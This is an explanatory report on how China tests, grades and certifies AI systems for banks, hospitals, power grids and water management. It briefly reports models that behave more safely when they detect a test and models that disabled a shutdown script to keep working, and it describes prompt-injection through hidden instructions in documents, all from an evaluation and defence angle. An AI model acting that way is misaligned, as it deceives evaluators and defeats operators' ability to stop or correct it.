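F1 = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall)

TP and TN are the positive and negative cases the model classified correctly, FP are false alarms, and FN are positive cases it missed. Suppose a bank wants a model to flag loans priced above a limit, and 10 of 200 files contain one. A model that flags nothing is right about the other 190 files, so its accuracy is 95%, but its recall is zero. The standard warns that accuracy is unreliable when one class is much larger than the other.

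Running the test three times evens out the randomness in a model's answers but doesn't test it on any new documents. If a model scores 95% on 200 items, its true accuracy on similar material could be between about 91% and 98%. Even a model with a perfect score could get 1.5% of the figures in such material wrong.

For open-ended tasks such as summaries, people score the answers from 1 to 5, overall and on eight dimensions, including completeness, truthfulness and harmfulness. An answer gets 4 for truthfulness if the main facts are right but details such as years, figures or names are slightly off. The interest rate in a summary of a loan contract could count as one of those details, so a model could make the mistake the bank is worried about and still score well.

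Averages are even less suitable for harmful output. If a model scores 5 on harmfulness, the best mark, for 990 answers and 1 for the other ten, its average is 4.96. Someone responsible for safety would want to read the ten bad answers and find out what they have in common and whether an attacker can trigger them at will.

A capability score summarises performance over many tasks, while a safety finding describes a particular failure, what triggers it and what harm it could do. One reproducible case can be enough to establish a finding. Peking University researchers found that the phrase "the distance between two paths in a tree" could make DeepSeek's R1 reason endlessly, according to ChinAI. A hospital running R1 on a shared server would want to know this even if the model scored well on average, because a few such requests might slow the service for everyone.

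### Content safety and functional safety

Most of these tests examine what a model writes. In *M3-SafetyBench*, 杨, 程 and colleagues distinguish this content safety from functional safety, which concerns the data, code, hardware and software of the whole system. They tested the content safety of 19 Chinese models with more than 170,000 prompts and examined some of the models for functional faults.

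The content test covers 20 general scenarios and 10 in education. For factual subjects, the model picks from 20 options. For open questions, the researchers trained a second model to judge whether the answer is safe. They also rewrote many prompts as attacks, for example by asking the model to play a role or adding a fake citation to make a harmful claim look authoritative.

For functional safety, testers attack the system using known vulnerabilities, and specialists review the results. They score each vulnerability by the share of functions, users and data types it affects, and by the damage it could do. Tests of four models show how the two kinds of result can differ.

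| Model | Overall content score, out of 100 (higher is better) | Functional risk, out of 10 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 91.70 | 4.8, data security |
| Baichuan2-13B | 86.39 | 3, model security |
| GLM-4-9B | 84.20 | 2, system security |
| Baichuan2-7B | 82.91 | 3, model security |

The model with the best content score also had the highest functional risk score, 4.8. The risk scores concern different types of fault, so they don't support a strict ranking, but a buyer who saw only the content scores would have missed the problem. Most of the functional faults were in the operating system and the services running the model, and included data sent without encryption. A much smaller Qwen2 model also scored 4.8, which is consistent with the faults being in the surrounding software. Whoever installs the model has to fix such faults, and a certificate for the model can't show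 whether the installer has fixed them.

The content scores are somewhat generous. 杨 and colleagues counted disputed answers as safe. They also counted multiple-choice responses as correct if they contained no option or more than one, although this affected fewer than 1% of responses. Political scenarios have a weight of 0.5 in the overall score, compared with 0.3 for personal safety and 0.2 for everything else. The benchmark includes 447 general health questions but no specialised tests for medicine, finance or law, a gap the researchers acknowledge.

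### Memorised questions and models that detect tests

A good score is useful only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. In an early study, *A Trusted Evaluation System for Safe Deployment of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues sent more than a million queries to models including ChatGPT, LLaMA and OPT. Small errors in a question could change the answer unexpectedly, and the models answered inconsistently when questions with similar meanings used different words. ChatGPT also correctly answered questions that the researchers had severely corrupted. It had probably memorised them, in which case the test was measuring memory.

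Those models are now several generations old, so the specific results are out of date, but memorised questions are still a risk for any test that uses public data. GB/T 45288.2 lets testers combine open-source datasets with their own, and requires regular updates. One of its human-scored dimensions is consistency between different wordings. 杨 and colleagues generate questions from source documents, which makes it easy to add new ones and remove outdated ones, but they haven't yet set up regular updates.

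More recent research supports TC260's concern about models that detect tests. CAICT cites a study in which large reasoning models, and agents with memory, behaved more safely during tests than in realistic settings. Keeping the questions secret doesn't solve this, because a model can recognise a test it has never seen if the prompts look artificial. The remedies CAICT lists include tests disguised as routine tasks. A test for a bank could hide a malicious instruction in an otherwise ordinary loan file and check whether the tool follows it.

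In May 2026 the market regulator and the National Development and Reform Commission released guidelines on AI metrology, the science of measurement applied to AI (Xinhua's *Chinese authorities unveil roadmap for AI metrology capacity building* (2026)). The aim is to make AI performance "measurable, comparable and traceable", according to Huanqiu's *两部门布局人工智能计量能力建设* (2026). The authorities want reference datasets, measurement standards and national research centres, with work in 14 fields including medicine and transport. Among other things, they want to measure the reliability of diagnostic algorithms. The regulator sees this as a shift from expanding computing power to improving quality, according to Tang's *Advancing AI Metrology Capabilities* (2026).

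If the programme succeeds, a hospital should be able to compare results from two laboratories that test the same model. But once a reference dataset becomes public, a developer can train a model on it, and the model will then do better on that dataset than on other data.

### From a tested model to a working system

A certificate covers only the version tested, so a bank needs to know how much any later changes to the system could matter. Further training can change a model's safety even with a little data. CAICT describes research in which a small, carefully chosen set of questions and answers made a model's output safer at low cost. Training on loan files might make a model's output less safe, and the bank can find out only by repeating the safety tests afterwards.

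With retrieval, the model looks up documents before answering, so the answer depends on the document collection as well as the model. A hospital assistant that accurately quotes an outdated guideline can still give the wrong dose. Tools let the model act on other systems, for example by entering figures in a loan system. An employee may notice a wrong figure in a chat window, but if the model enters it directly, it changes a customer's contract. Tests of the model's text don't examine what the tool is allowed to do.

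An update can raise one safety score and lower another. In M3-SafetyBench, the overall content score of Qwen's 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 80.83 in version 2 to 85.87 in version 2.5, but its score for resisting attacks fell from 80.39 to 78.92. The seven-billion-parameter model has the same pattern in the results table, but the article's text describes an improvement, so that comparison is less certain. A buyer told only that the new version is "safer overall" would not know that it was slightly easier to attack.

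A base model's certificate can help a bank draw up a shortlist, because a model that reads contracts badly is unlikely to become good at it when the bank connects a database. But the certificate can be misleading if a supplier presents it as evidence about the finished system. CAICT, which issues such certificates, advises organisations to test the configuration, attached data and guardrails before launch, and to reassess the risks after any major change.

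For the loan tool, that test could be simple. The bank could run the finished system on its own past files, including bad scans, and compare the extracted figures with those its staff have already verified. If it checked 3,000 randomly chosen figures and found no errors, it could be 95% confident that the error rate on similar files was below 0.1%, which is more specific evidence than any certificate discussed here offers.

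### Laboratories that work with the firms they test

Many of the institutions that set and run these tests work closely with the companies that take them. CAICT builds its benchmark with an industry alliance, and in its governance report it thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the Postal Savings Bank for guidance and support. Ant, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Zhipu helped draft GB/T 45288.2. Huawei, Ant, ICBC and the Agricultural Bank of China joined state testing bodies in writing TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide to the secure use of AI.

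Testing companies have commercial interests too. The security firm 永信至诚 (Integrity Technology) helped write a white paper on AI risk testing led by the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, according to Huanqiu's *永信至诚深度参编《人工智能安全风险测评(2025 年)》白皮书正式发布*, an article that reads like a company release. The firm also sells a platform for testing models, so it benefits if official guidance favours that kind of test.

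The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds its own large models and also runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, Paul Triolo describes the laboratory as at once a developer, a state-supported research institution, a commercial operation and a potential evaluator of its competitors. He found little public evidence that it can legally demand access to other companies' models before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval.

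Triolo also gives the best argument for this arrangement. Evaluators of advanced models need more than a chat window, and may need to examine intermediate versions from training, the model's internal activity and the software that runs it. People who have built such models know where to look, and companies know which attacks they face in practice. A laboratory that worked with none of them could easily end up with weak tests and no access.

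There is good reason to think these laboratories can find faults, but their record of reporting them is mixed. CAICT rated two models from well-known developers as high risk and found serious hallucination in every model it tested, so working with industry hasn't prevented unwelcome findings. But it didn't name the models, so the results put little pressure on any particular company and give buyers little help. By contrast, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government testing centre CAISI, names the model and reports mixed performance on safeguards and security. CAISI has its own interests, since it is assessing a foreign competitor's product, but naming the model allows other testers to check the results.

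A Chinese buyer, such as a hospital or bank, could get part of the same benefit by commissioning the test itself and making full disclosure a condition of purchase. The laboratory would then work for the party that stands to lose from a missed fault, and the supplier could no longer choose which results the buyer sees.

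## Risk grading of applications in power, water and medicine

Even a thorough test commissioned by the buyer measures only how often a model is wrong. How much an error matters depends on what people or machines do with the answer. If a power company's model drafts a notice about planned maintenance and gets a street name wrong, someone has to send a correction. If the same model advises the dispatcher who directs switching on the grid, a wrong answer about which line is safe to disconnect could black out a district or injure a repair crew.

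Suppose the model answers one question in 1,000 wrongly and dispatchers ask it 200 questions a day. It will give a wrong answer about every five days. If the dispatchers catch 99% of these, they will act on one about every 500 days. If the company instead lets the model carry out its own answers unchecked, the model will take a wrong action about every five days. The model's error rate is the same in both cases, so the company could not determine which arrangement is acceptable by testing the model alone.

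Wu Jiangxing of the Chinese Academy of Engineering similarly said at a conference in January 2026 that power, finance and government could promote AI widely only once they understood how much damage its errors could do and who would be responsible (Huanqiu, *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防*, 2026). Chinese standards bodies are trying to assess the potential damage by grading applications.

### The draft grading standard

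In September 2025 TC260 began recruiting help for a formal national standard for classifying and grading the security of AI applications, and it released a draft on 15 July 2026. China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) explains the method, which developers and operators are meant to use on their own applications.

They start by classifying the application by three factors:

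- the scenario, meaning the sector and setting, such as healthcare or public services
- the task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously
- the application's intelligence, meaning how capable and autonomous it is.

They then judge how likely each risk is and how severe its effects would be. An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. The grades are low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. If the results differ, the strictest one sets the overall grade.

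The table shows how a power company might grade an assistant that answers dispatchers' questions about operating rules. The scenario is a power grid, which is probably critical infrastructure. The task is decision support, and the assistant can search documents but can't operate equipment. The levels are illustrative judgements, not values from the draft.

| Risk domain | What could go wrong | Illustrative level |
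|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | An instruction hidden in a document makes the assistant reveal details of the network | Relatively serious |
| Information | The assistant quotes a rule that the company has replaced | General |
| Physical world | A dispatcher follows wrong advice and cuts off supply or endangers a crew | Major |
| Cognition and derivative risks | Dispatchers get used to the assistant and stop checking it | Relatively serious |
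| Ethics | Nobody knows who is responsible for a decision based on its advice | General |

The overall grade is major because the strictest-grade rule uses the highest grade in any row. Numbering the levels from one to five and averaging them would give 2.8, or roughly "relatively serious", which would understate the physical risk. The same model might be graded low or general in every row if it only drafted maintenance notices, but its physical risk could reach the top level if it could switch lines by itself.

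The rule's weakness is that its result can depend on a single judgement. Another assessor might rate the physical risk as only relatively serious, since grids have automatic protection and dispatchers have other sources of information. That would lower the overall grade by one level. Companies that grade their own applications have an incentive to choose the lower rating, and they will rarely have enough data on serious failures for anyone to prove them wrong. The rule may also give so many of a power company's applications the same high grade that the grade no longer helps the company decide which to examine first.

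SESEC lists the factors in version 2.0 of TC260's framework as scenario, intelligence and scale of use. The draft standard replaces scale with task, but TC260 still lists scale in version 3.0 of the framework, published two months after the draft. An assessor can consider the number of people affected when judging severity, but a hospital that grades only its own installation may overlook 500 other hospitals that use the same tool and could all receive the same faulty update on the same day.

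According to China Briefing, the draft explains how to grade an application but doesn't specify a particular test or safeguard for each grade. A power company whose assistant was graded "major" would know that the assistant needs strong evidence behind it, but the company or its regulator would still have to decide what evidence is enough.

The standard is still a draft and is not yet binding. Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method* lists it as in consultation until 13 September 2027. China Briefing gives the same deadline and calls the 14-month period unusually long. The year may be a mistake, because 13 September 2026 was exactly 60 days after the release, and 60 days is a normal comment period for a Chinese national standard. A grade under the standard would be separate from the grade a company's network receives under the public security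 ministry's protection scheme.

### Other risk scales and the missing sector guides

A different risk standard, YD/T 7173-2026, took effect on 1 November 2026. CAICT wrote this industry standard with 22 universities, research institutes and companies, and the industry ministry approved it. It grades risks as severe, high, medium or low. 第一财经's *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度* (2026) gives examples of the lowest and highest levels. A risk is low if it would cause an organisation minor financial loss or damage to its reputation. It is severe if it would stop a key part of the business, leak critical data, cause serious financial damage or ruin the organisation's reputation.

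These examples describe harm to organisations, so they are a poor guide for a hospital. A wrong dose could kill one patient without stopping any of the hospital's work or leaking any data, and an assessor who relied on the examples alone might grade that risk too low. The reliability requirement has a similar limitation. It calls for a value alignment mechanism that reduces harmful or inappropriate output and keeps results in line with intended goals and ethical norms, which is not the same as measuring how often a dose is right. CAICT's planned trials of the standard in finance and medicine would be a good opportunity to add examples of harm to patients.

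More specific rules could come from TC260's guides for individual sectors. Sina's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026) reports that members of TC260's AI working group voted on 18 July 2026 on moving six of these guides to public comment. The six cover broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services, but not power or water. The emergency management guide may be relevant to flood response, but organising an evacuation is a different task from deciding how much water to release from a dam.

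TC260's January 2026 draft general guide to secure AI use also names no power or water body among its drafters, though it lists the information or data centres of the health, education and emergency authorities. Utilities have their own ministries and engineering rules, so their absence doesn't mean they use AI without supervision. But a power company looking for a large-model guide written for its sector would have to look elsewhere, and the most relevant work is a research method.

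### Wei and colleagues' method for the power sector

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Research on large model security risk assessment system based on business scenarios* that earlier research divided security into technical layers, such as computing power, algorithms, data and content, without measuring how these layers combine in a particular business. They also worry about chains of failure. For example, an assistant might misstate a rule, an engineer might copy the mistake into a switching plan, and a scheduling system might then send the plan to several substations.

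The lead researchers work at the China Electronic Product Reliability and Environment Test Research Institute, which is under the industry ministry. Their co-authors come from a Guangdong power AI institute and the finance company of China Southern Power Grid, which runs the grid in five southern provinces.

The method's three dimensions are security capabilities (the protections a system needs), modality (the kinds of data the model handles), and the model's role and interactions in the business. Modality affects risk because a dispatch assistant that also reads photographs of equipment can misread a gauge, and an attacker can hide instructions in an image as well as in text. The third dimension includes whether the model answers a dispatcher's question or issues an order. Assessors use these dimensions to identify risks to the business and the assets it relies on, then analyse the risks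 and give them numerical values.

TC260's draft covers the model's role through its task factor, but modality isn't one of its three classification factors. Wei and colleagues' dimensions are therefore probably more useful to an engineer deciding what to protect, while TC260's factors are better for sorting many applications quickly.

Numerical risk assessment has a long history in Chinese information security. The 2007 national standard on the subject expressed the general relationship as:

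Risk = R(L(T, V), F(Ia, Va))

L is the likelihood of an incident, which depends on the threats (T) and the system's vulnerabilities (V). F is the loss, which depends on the value of the affected asset (Ia) and the severity of the vulnerability (Va). R is the function that combines likelihood and loss, and the choice of function can change the result a great deal. If an assessor multiplies two scores from 1 to 5, a dispatch error with a likelihood of 2 and a loss of 4 gets the same score, 8, as a typing error in public notices with a likelihood of 4 and a loss of 2. Few grid operators would consider the two equally urgent. Assessors who use a numerical method should therefore check how it treats rare, very damaging events.

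Wei and colleagues' method lets assessors adapt the dimensions to the business, technology and requirements of an industry or region, so a hospital and a power company could both use it. But if each assessor adapts it differently, scores from two power companies may not be comparable.

Wei and colleagues tried the method on a large model that answers questions about power dispatch, and they conclude that the case verifies the method's comprehensiveness, accuracy and feasibility. The case is good evidence of feasibility because it shows that a team could carry out the assessment on a real kind of application. It is much weaker evidence of comprehensiveness and accuracy. To show that the method is comprehensive, researchers need a way to find the risks it missed, such as having a separate team attack the system afterwards. To show that its scores are accurate, they need to compare them with,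 for example, later incidents or independent assessors' scores.

If a method works on its only trial, a reader can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails less than 95% of the time, by the same calculation used earlier for test questions. Ten successes out of ten would lower that limit to about 26%, but the trials would also need to include different kinds of application. A question-answering assistant is one of the safer uses of a model in a control room, so success with it wouldn't show that the method can grade a system that sends commands to equipment.

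Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*, start from real security incidents. AI and human experts together break each incident down on a standard "risk label card". The researchers then grade risks as high, medium or low using a modified version of DREAD, a software security method that scores damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Starting from incidents keeps the assessment close to failures that have happened, but it could miss failures that are new to a sector. DREAD was also designed for attacks, and it is hard to say how "exploitable" an ordinary hallucination is.

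Anyone comparing risk reports has to check which scale each one uses. "High" is the top grade in Jia and colleagues' scheme and the second highest in the industry ministry's standard, while TC260's draft has no "high" grade.

### The Shangshan water model

On 25 August 2026 the Ministry of Water Resources announced that its Shangshan large model had become the first in the water sector to clear filing. The ministry's information centre developed the model. The central and Beijing cyberspace authorities reviewed it under the interim measures on generative AI, according to China Daily's *China's water sector secures first generative AI model approval* (2026).

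The ministry said that the model was already in use for flood control in river basins, for monitoring rivers, lakes and reservoirs, and for operating and managing water projects. These uses are much more consequential than most uses of a public chatbot. "Flood control" could mean summarising rainfall reports or recommending when to open a dam's gates, and these could get very different grades under TC260's draft. The ministry didn't specify which it meant in its announcement.

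Shangshan's clearance is reasonable evidence that the model meets the common rules on content and data. Filing mainly checks for unacceptable content, so it provides little evidence that the model can predict how fast a reservoir will fill, or that an engineer checks its advice before anyone releases water. The model was already in use by the time the ministry announced the clearance, so the ministry evidently didn't treat filing as permission for those uses.

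The ministry also said its information centre and partner institutions had built security safeguards and a system for evaluating the model's capabilities. Results from that system would be far more useful to a dam operator than the filing. The operator would want to know how closely the model predicted the height and timing of past flood peaks, how often it raised false alarms, and whether it did better than the hydrological models engineers already use. A wrong forecast could lead the operator to release water too late, which can endanger the dam and the people below it, or to release too much too early, which wastes water and can cause flooding downstream.

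Even a good test would have trouble covering the worst floods, because they are rare. A flood that has a 1% chance of occurring in any year has only about an 18% chance of appearing in a 20-year record. A model could perform well on every flood in that record and still fail in a worse one. Testers can add older floods, but the model may have memorised the famous ones.

The ministry is also developing detailed simulations of water flow and digital twins, which are computer models of real rivers and structures. Engineers could use these to check a recommendation from Shangshan before anyone acts on it. If the recommendation was to open two gates for six hours, they could simulate the effect on the reservoir and the towns downstream. The simulation relies on physics, so it is less likely to make the same mistakes as a language model. However, both can be wrong if they use the same faulty rainfall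 forecast.

### Medical rules and the doctor's confirmation

Medicine has clearer limits on what a model may decide. In 2022 the National Health Commission and the national administration for traditional Chinese medicine issued trial rules on online care. The rules barred AI software from standing in for a doctor and from generating prescriptions automatically. The doctor who saw the patient had to write the prescription. A model could still help, for example by looking up a drug interaction.

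Under 2021 guidance from China's drug regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, software counts as a medical device if its main function is to process data from medical devices, such as scans, for a medical purpose. Such software belongs in Class III, which has the strictest controls, if its algorithm isn't well established and it helps doctors decide on a diagnosis or treatment. Software that processes only patients' descriptions of their symptoms, or the written conclusions of test reports, generally doesn't count as a medical device.

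That boundary made more sense when most medical AI analysed images. A large model can suggest a diagnosis from a patient's complaints and the text of a radiology report, without analysing the scan itself. Such a model is much less likely to need device approval than one that interprets scans, so the hospital may have no approval to rely on, even though a mistake by either could harm the patient equally.

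TC260's draft healthcare guide, released in June 2026, would cover both kinds of tool. According to LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026), it would keep doctors as the decision-makers and limit AI to an assisting role. A doctor would have to review and confirm AI output, including suggested diagnoses and treatment plans, and consider the patient's medical history and lifestyle. Hospitals should tell patients how far AI is involved, and patients could refuse it. The comment period ended on 24 June, after less than two weeks. The health guide that the working group considered in July was to be a national technical guidance document, which is a more formal kind of text but still not binding.

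Requiring a doctor to confirm a suggested treatment is sensible, because the doctor can examine the patient and may know things that aren't in the record. The protection this gives depends on how much time the doctor has. A doctor who sees 60 outpatients in four hours has four minutes for each. If comparing the suggestion with the patient's history takes two minutes, it uses half the appointment. A busy doctor may well confirm a plausible suggestion without checking it, and the hospital's records would look the same as if the doctor had checked.

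If a hospital's software puts an AI summary at the top of every record, a doctor can't easily treat a patient without it. To respect a patient's right to refuse, the hospital would need to be able to switch the tool off for that patient and still provide the same quality of care.

A clinical evaluation should measure how well doctors perform with the model, as well as how well the model performs alone. A model that is right 95% of the time may not help if doctors reject its good advice and accept its bad advice. A hospital could randomly assign similar cases to doctors working with or without the model, then have specialists judge the diagnoses without knowing which group each case came from. Medical exam scores can't replace this comparison, because exam writers have already selected the relevant facts, while a patient may forget to mention them.

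Such a trial needs many patients. Suppose doctors make a significant error in 10% of cases without the model, and the hospital hopes the model will reduce this to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about 3,200 cases in each group. Errors that cause serious harm are much rarer, so even this trial might include too few of them to compare. The hospital would therefore have to keep recording errors after launch and be willing to withdraw the model if they increased.

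### Limits on autonomy in utilities and hospitals

The medical drafts limit a model to giving advice. For utilities, the closest equivalents are proposed standards on agents, AI systems that can use software tools to carry out tasks. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) describes two of these proposed standards.

One, on how agents process data, would require stronger controls in high-impact situations involving critical infrastructure, state authorities or automated high-risk operations, including verification by two people "where necessary". At a power company, for example, two dispatchers might have to approve an agent's request to disconnect a line. If each independently misses 10% of bad requests, both will miss only 1%. But if the second dispatcher sees the first one's approval and trusts it, both could still miss close to 10%. The second dispatcher should therefore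 check the original data before seeing the first one's decision.

The other proposal, from the CAC, would be a mandatory national standard for agents on phones, computers and in the cloud. It would cover human intervention in high-risk operations, limits on permissions, activity logs, blocking of abnormal behaviour and emergency shutdown. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, is leading the drafting. Critics say that the definition of an agent is still unclear and that binding rules could come too early for an immature technology. The definition matters for utilities, where automatic controllers have operated equipment for decades without a language model. A loose definition could cover those controllers, while a narrow one could leave out a model that only writes commands for an older controller to carry out.

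China's ethics rules for science and technology single out highly autonomous decision systems for situations involving safety or health risks, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China*. TC260's ethics guidelines from May 2026 emphasise human leadership over AI, though the World Internet Conference (2026) describes them as a reference document based on principles. An engineer can't tell from such principles whether an agent may adjust a pump by 2% overnight without consulting anyone. Someone has to specify which actions the agent may take alone, which need approval, and which it must be unable to take.

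TC260's Framework 3.0 cites industry reports of models that, when a user told them to stop, changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. A control room therefore shouldn't rely on the agent to obey a stop command. The operator should be able to cut the agent's access to the equipment with a switch that the agent can't reach. Staff also need to be ready to take over at once, because a pump station or an intensive care ward can't pause while someone works out what the agent was doing.

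## Securing the system that hosts the model

A shutdown switch that the agent can't reach is of little use if an intruder can reach it, and a hospital can't rely on a well-tested model if someone can replace it. China regulated computer security long before large models were in use, and banks, hospitals and utilities have to satisfy those older rules as well as the newer ones on AI.

### Grading and testing under the Multi-Level Protection Scheme

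The Ministry of Public Security runs the main regime, the Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS). Article 23 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, requires network operators to follow the scheme. They must put someone in charge of security, guard against viruses and intrusions, back up and encrypt important data, and keep network logs for at least six months.

An operator first grades its own system from 1 to 5. Under the national grading guide, GB/T 22240-2020, the level depends on who would suffer if someone damaged the system, and how badly.

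| Who or what would suffer | Ordinary harm | Serious harm | Especially serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people and organisations | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Social order and the public interest | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| National security | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The operator grades the system's data and its service separately, and the higher result becomes the system's level. If a hospital uses a model to summarise patient records and a leak would seriously harm the public interest, the system is level 3, even if doctors could manage without it for a week. The grade reflects the damage from theft, tampering or an outage, but not from a wrong dose suggested by a model that is working as installed. TC260's draft grading of AI applications would count that damage too.

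Under the Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS), operators file systems at level 2 and above with the police. In 2025 they had to update these filings between 8 March and 30 November, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). *Cybersecurity 2026* also lists MLPS certification among the mandatory requirements for AI services that come before the Cyberspace Administration of China, so the scheme matters to suppliers of public chatbots too.

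Systems at level 3 or above need testing at least once a year. The law firm Han Kun's *筑安于数* (2026) traces this rule to police guidance. The operator usually hires the tester. In November 2026, a district hospital in Xi'an offered up to 286,000 yuan for a year's evaluation of its networks, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Expands Cybersecurity Labeling Rules as Local Hospitals Tighten Network Audits* (2026). Bidders needed a national certificate for MLPS testing, and firms from outside Shaanxi also needed registration papers approved by the province's police. These conditions are stricter than those for most AI tests, which any laboratory can offer.

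The national standard for the test is GB/T 28448-2019, which took effect in December 2019. Testers interview staff, inspect documents and settings, and test the controls. They cover the server room, the network and its boundaries, the computers and applications, and how the organisation manages its staff, projects and maintenance. On a model server, they might check whether an administrator can log in with only a password, whether any computer in the hospital can reach the management page, and whether the backups work.

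Under the report template used from 2021, a system failed if it scored below 70 out of 100 or had any high-risk flaw. The second condition makes sense because an intruder needs only one way in. The ministry revised the template in 2025, so a hospital comparing reports from different years should look at the individual findings as well as the overall result.

### Large models inside the scheme

The ministry doesn't appear to have published MLPS test requirements specifically for large-model systems. The 2019 standard adds requirements for cloud computing, mobile devices, connected devices and industrial control, but it predates the wide use of large models. A tester can still apply the general requirements to a model server, but can easily miss some of the most important weaknesses.

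A hospital may correctly limit each doctor to the records of their own patients, but give the model's search tool an account that can read every record. A doctor who can't open a colleague's file could then ask the assistant to summarise it. A tester would have to ask the assistant for that summary to find the flaw, since both accounts might look correctly configured on their own. Similarly, a firewall won't stop an injection attack, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a loan application, because the bank wants the application to get through.

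In December 2025 the ministry proposed extending its police cybersecurity inspections to companies that process data and personal information, and adding reviews of algorithmic recommendation systems (MLex's *China proposes broader police cybersecurity checks in draft revamp* (2025)). But these systems rank content for users, so a review designed for them might not cover a hospital assistant.

TC260 has done more on the equipment. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) describes documents from late 2025 on AI accelerator chips and on all-in-one machines, which are servers sold with a large model already installed. In January 2026 the committee adopted a practice guide on the security functions of accelerator chips, with basic and enhanced levels (Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted Network Security Standard Practice Guide*). These functions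 matter most when several organisations share chips, because one customer's data could remain in memory when the next customer's job starts.

### The cryptography assessment

A separate assessment covers "commercial cryptography", which in Chinese law means encryption and related techniques that protect information other than state secrets. Other rules apply to systems that hold state secrets. Under the State Cryptography Administration's *商用密码应用安全性评估管理办法* (2023), assessors judge whether a system's use of cryptography is compliant, correct and effective. Only laboratories the administration has approved may issue results that count as proof to outsiders.

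A system can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, a bank might encrypt its loan files with an approved algorithm but store the key in a text file on the same server. A thief who copied the disk could then use the key to decrypt the files.

Operators of critical information infrastructure must carry out this assessment at least once a year, either themselves or through an approved laboratory. Banks that are not such operators have no yearly duty, according to Han Kun. On 20 November 2026 TC260 released a draft standard on cryptography for critical infrastructure, with general, technical, management, security assurance and implementation requirements. It is meant to give engineers practical ways to meet existing duties, and operators that neglect those duties face fines of 100,000 to 1 million yuan (ChinaTechNews' *China Seeks Public Comment on National Cryptography Standard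 for Critical Infrastructure* (2026)).

Encryption can protect questions and answers as they cross the network, and logs and documents in storage. But most systems have to decrypt the text before the model can process it, so someone who controls the running server can read what doctors are asking, even if the hospital has passed the assessment.

Cryptography can also show whether anyone has altered the model. The operator calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the file that holds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Changing even one weight produces a different hash. If the operator stores the original hash where an intruder can't change it, and compares it with a newly calculated one whenever the model starts, it will detect an altered or replaced file.

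### "Secure and reliable" chips

China also assesses the products from which operators build their systems. Since December 2023 the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center and a second state centre, which assesses secrecy-related technology, have published lists of products they consider *anquan kekao*, "secure and reliable". The first lists covered processors, operating systems and databases. On 26 May 2026, in their second announcement of the year, the centres added a category for AI training and inference chips. ("Inference" means running a trained model.)

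| Company | Chips on the first list |
|---|---|
| Huawei (HiSilicon) | Ascend 310, Ascend 910 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | Zhenwu M530, Zhenwu M890 |
| Biren | Biren 166 |
| Hygon | DCU-3G |
| Iluvatar CoreX | KCC-V100X |
| MetaX | MXC600 |
| Moore Threads | PH100 |

All nine chips received Level I, and the results are valid for three years (Li, *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List*, 2026). No AI chip has a higher level yet (DIGITIMES, *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement*, 2026). The centres assess a product's core technology and security, and whether its developer can keep supplying and supporting it. A chip could be well protected against attack and still be a poor choice for a power company if its maker couldn't deliver replacements.

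The lists support *xinchuang*, the state campaign to replace foreign technology in sensitive systems. Government bodies and state-owned companies often require a listed product, but commercial buyers usually care more about speed, price, availability and software, according to World Trade Scanner's *China Localises AI Chips*. A chip's absence doesn't mean it failed. Companies choose whether to submit their products, and Cambricon, a leading Chinese chipmaker missing from the May list, was on a separate procurement list the previous December (Tom's Hardware's *China certifies nine domestic AI chips for government procurement*).

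### Retesting a model after a change of chip

Moving a model from Nvidia chips to listed ones can change its answers even though the weights stay the same. Chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. In the common 16-bit format, for example, numbers above 2,048 go up in steps of two. Adding 1 to 2,048 therefore gives 2,048, and so does adding another 1, but adding the two ones together first gives 2,050.

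Different chips and their software split up calculations differently, so the scores a model gives to possible next words or digits may vary slightly. The highest-scoring option usually stays the same. But when two options are almost tied, as can easily happen with a badly scanned interest rate, the variation can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change too.

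Converting the weights causes larger changes. DeepSeek released its V3 model in an 8-bit floating-point format, and a chip that doesn't support this format needs a converted copy. Moving to a more precise format should do little harm, but compressing the weights further to save memory may reduce accuracy. An installer might also lower the limit on how long a document the model accepts so that everything fits on the new chip. The tool could then miss an interest-rate clause on the last page of a contract, even if its general test scores don't change.

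The best way to retest is to run the old and new systems on the same documents and examine where they disagree. Suppose a bank compares them on 3,000 figures, and the old system gets 30 wrong and the new one 39. That difference could easily be chance if the systems had read different documents. But here they read the same ones and shared 27 errors, while the new system made 12 errors of its own and the old one made three. If the systems were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur only about 3.5% of the time, so the bank would have good reason to look at the documents behind those 12 errors before switching over. It should also repeat its refusal and attack tests, since small changes in the scores can affect those answers.

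### The supply chain of an open-weight model

Many organisations download a model with published weights and run it on their own machines. This keeps their data in-house but makes them responsible for checking what they have downloaded.

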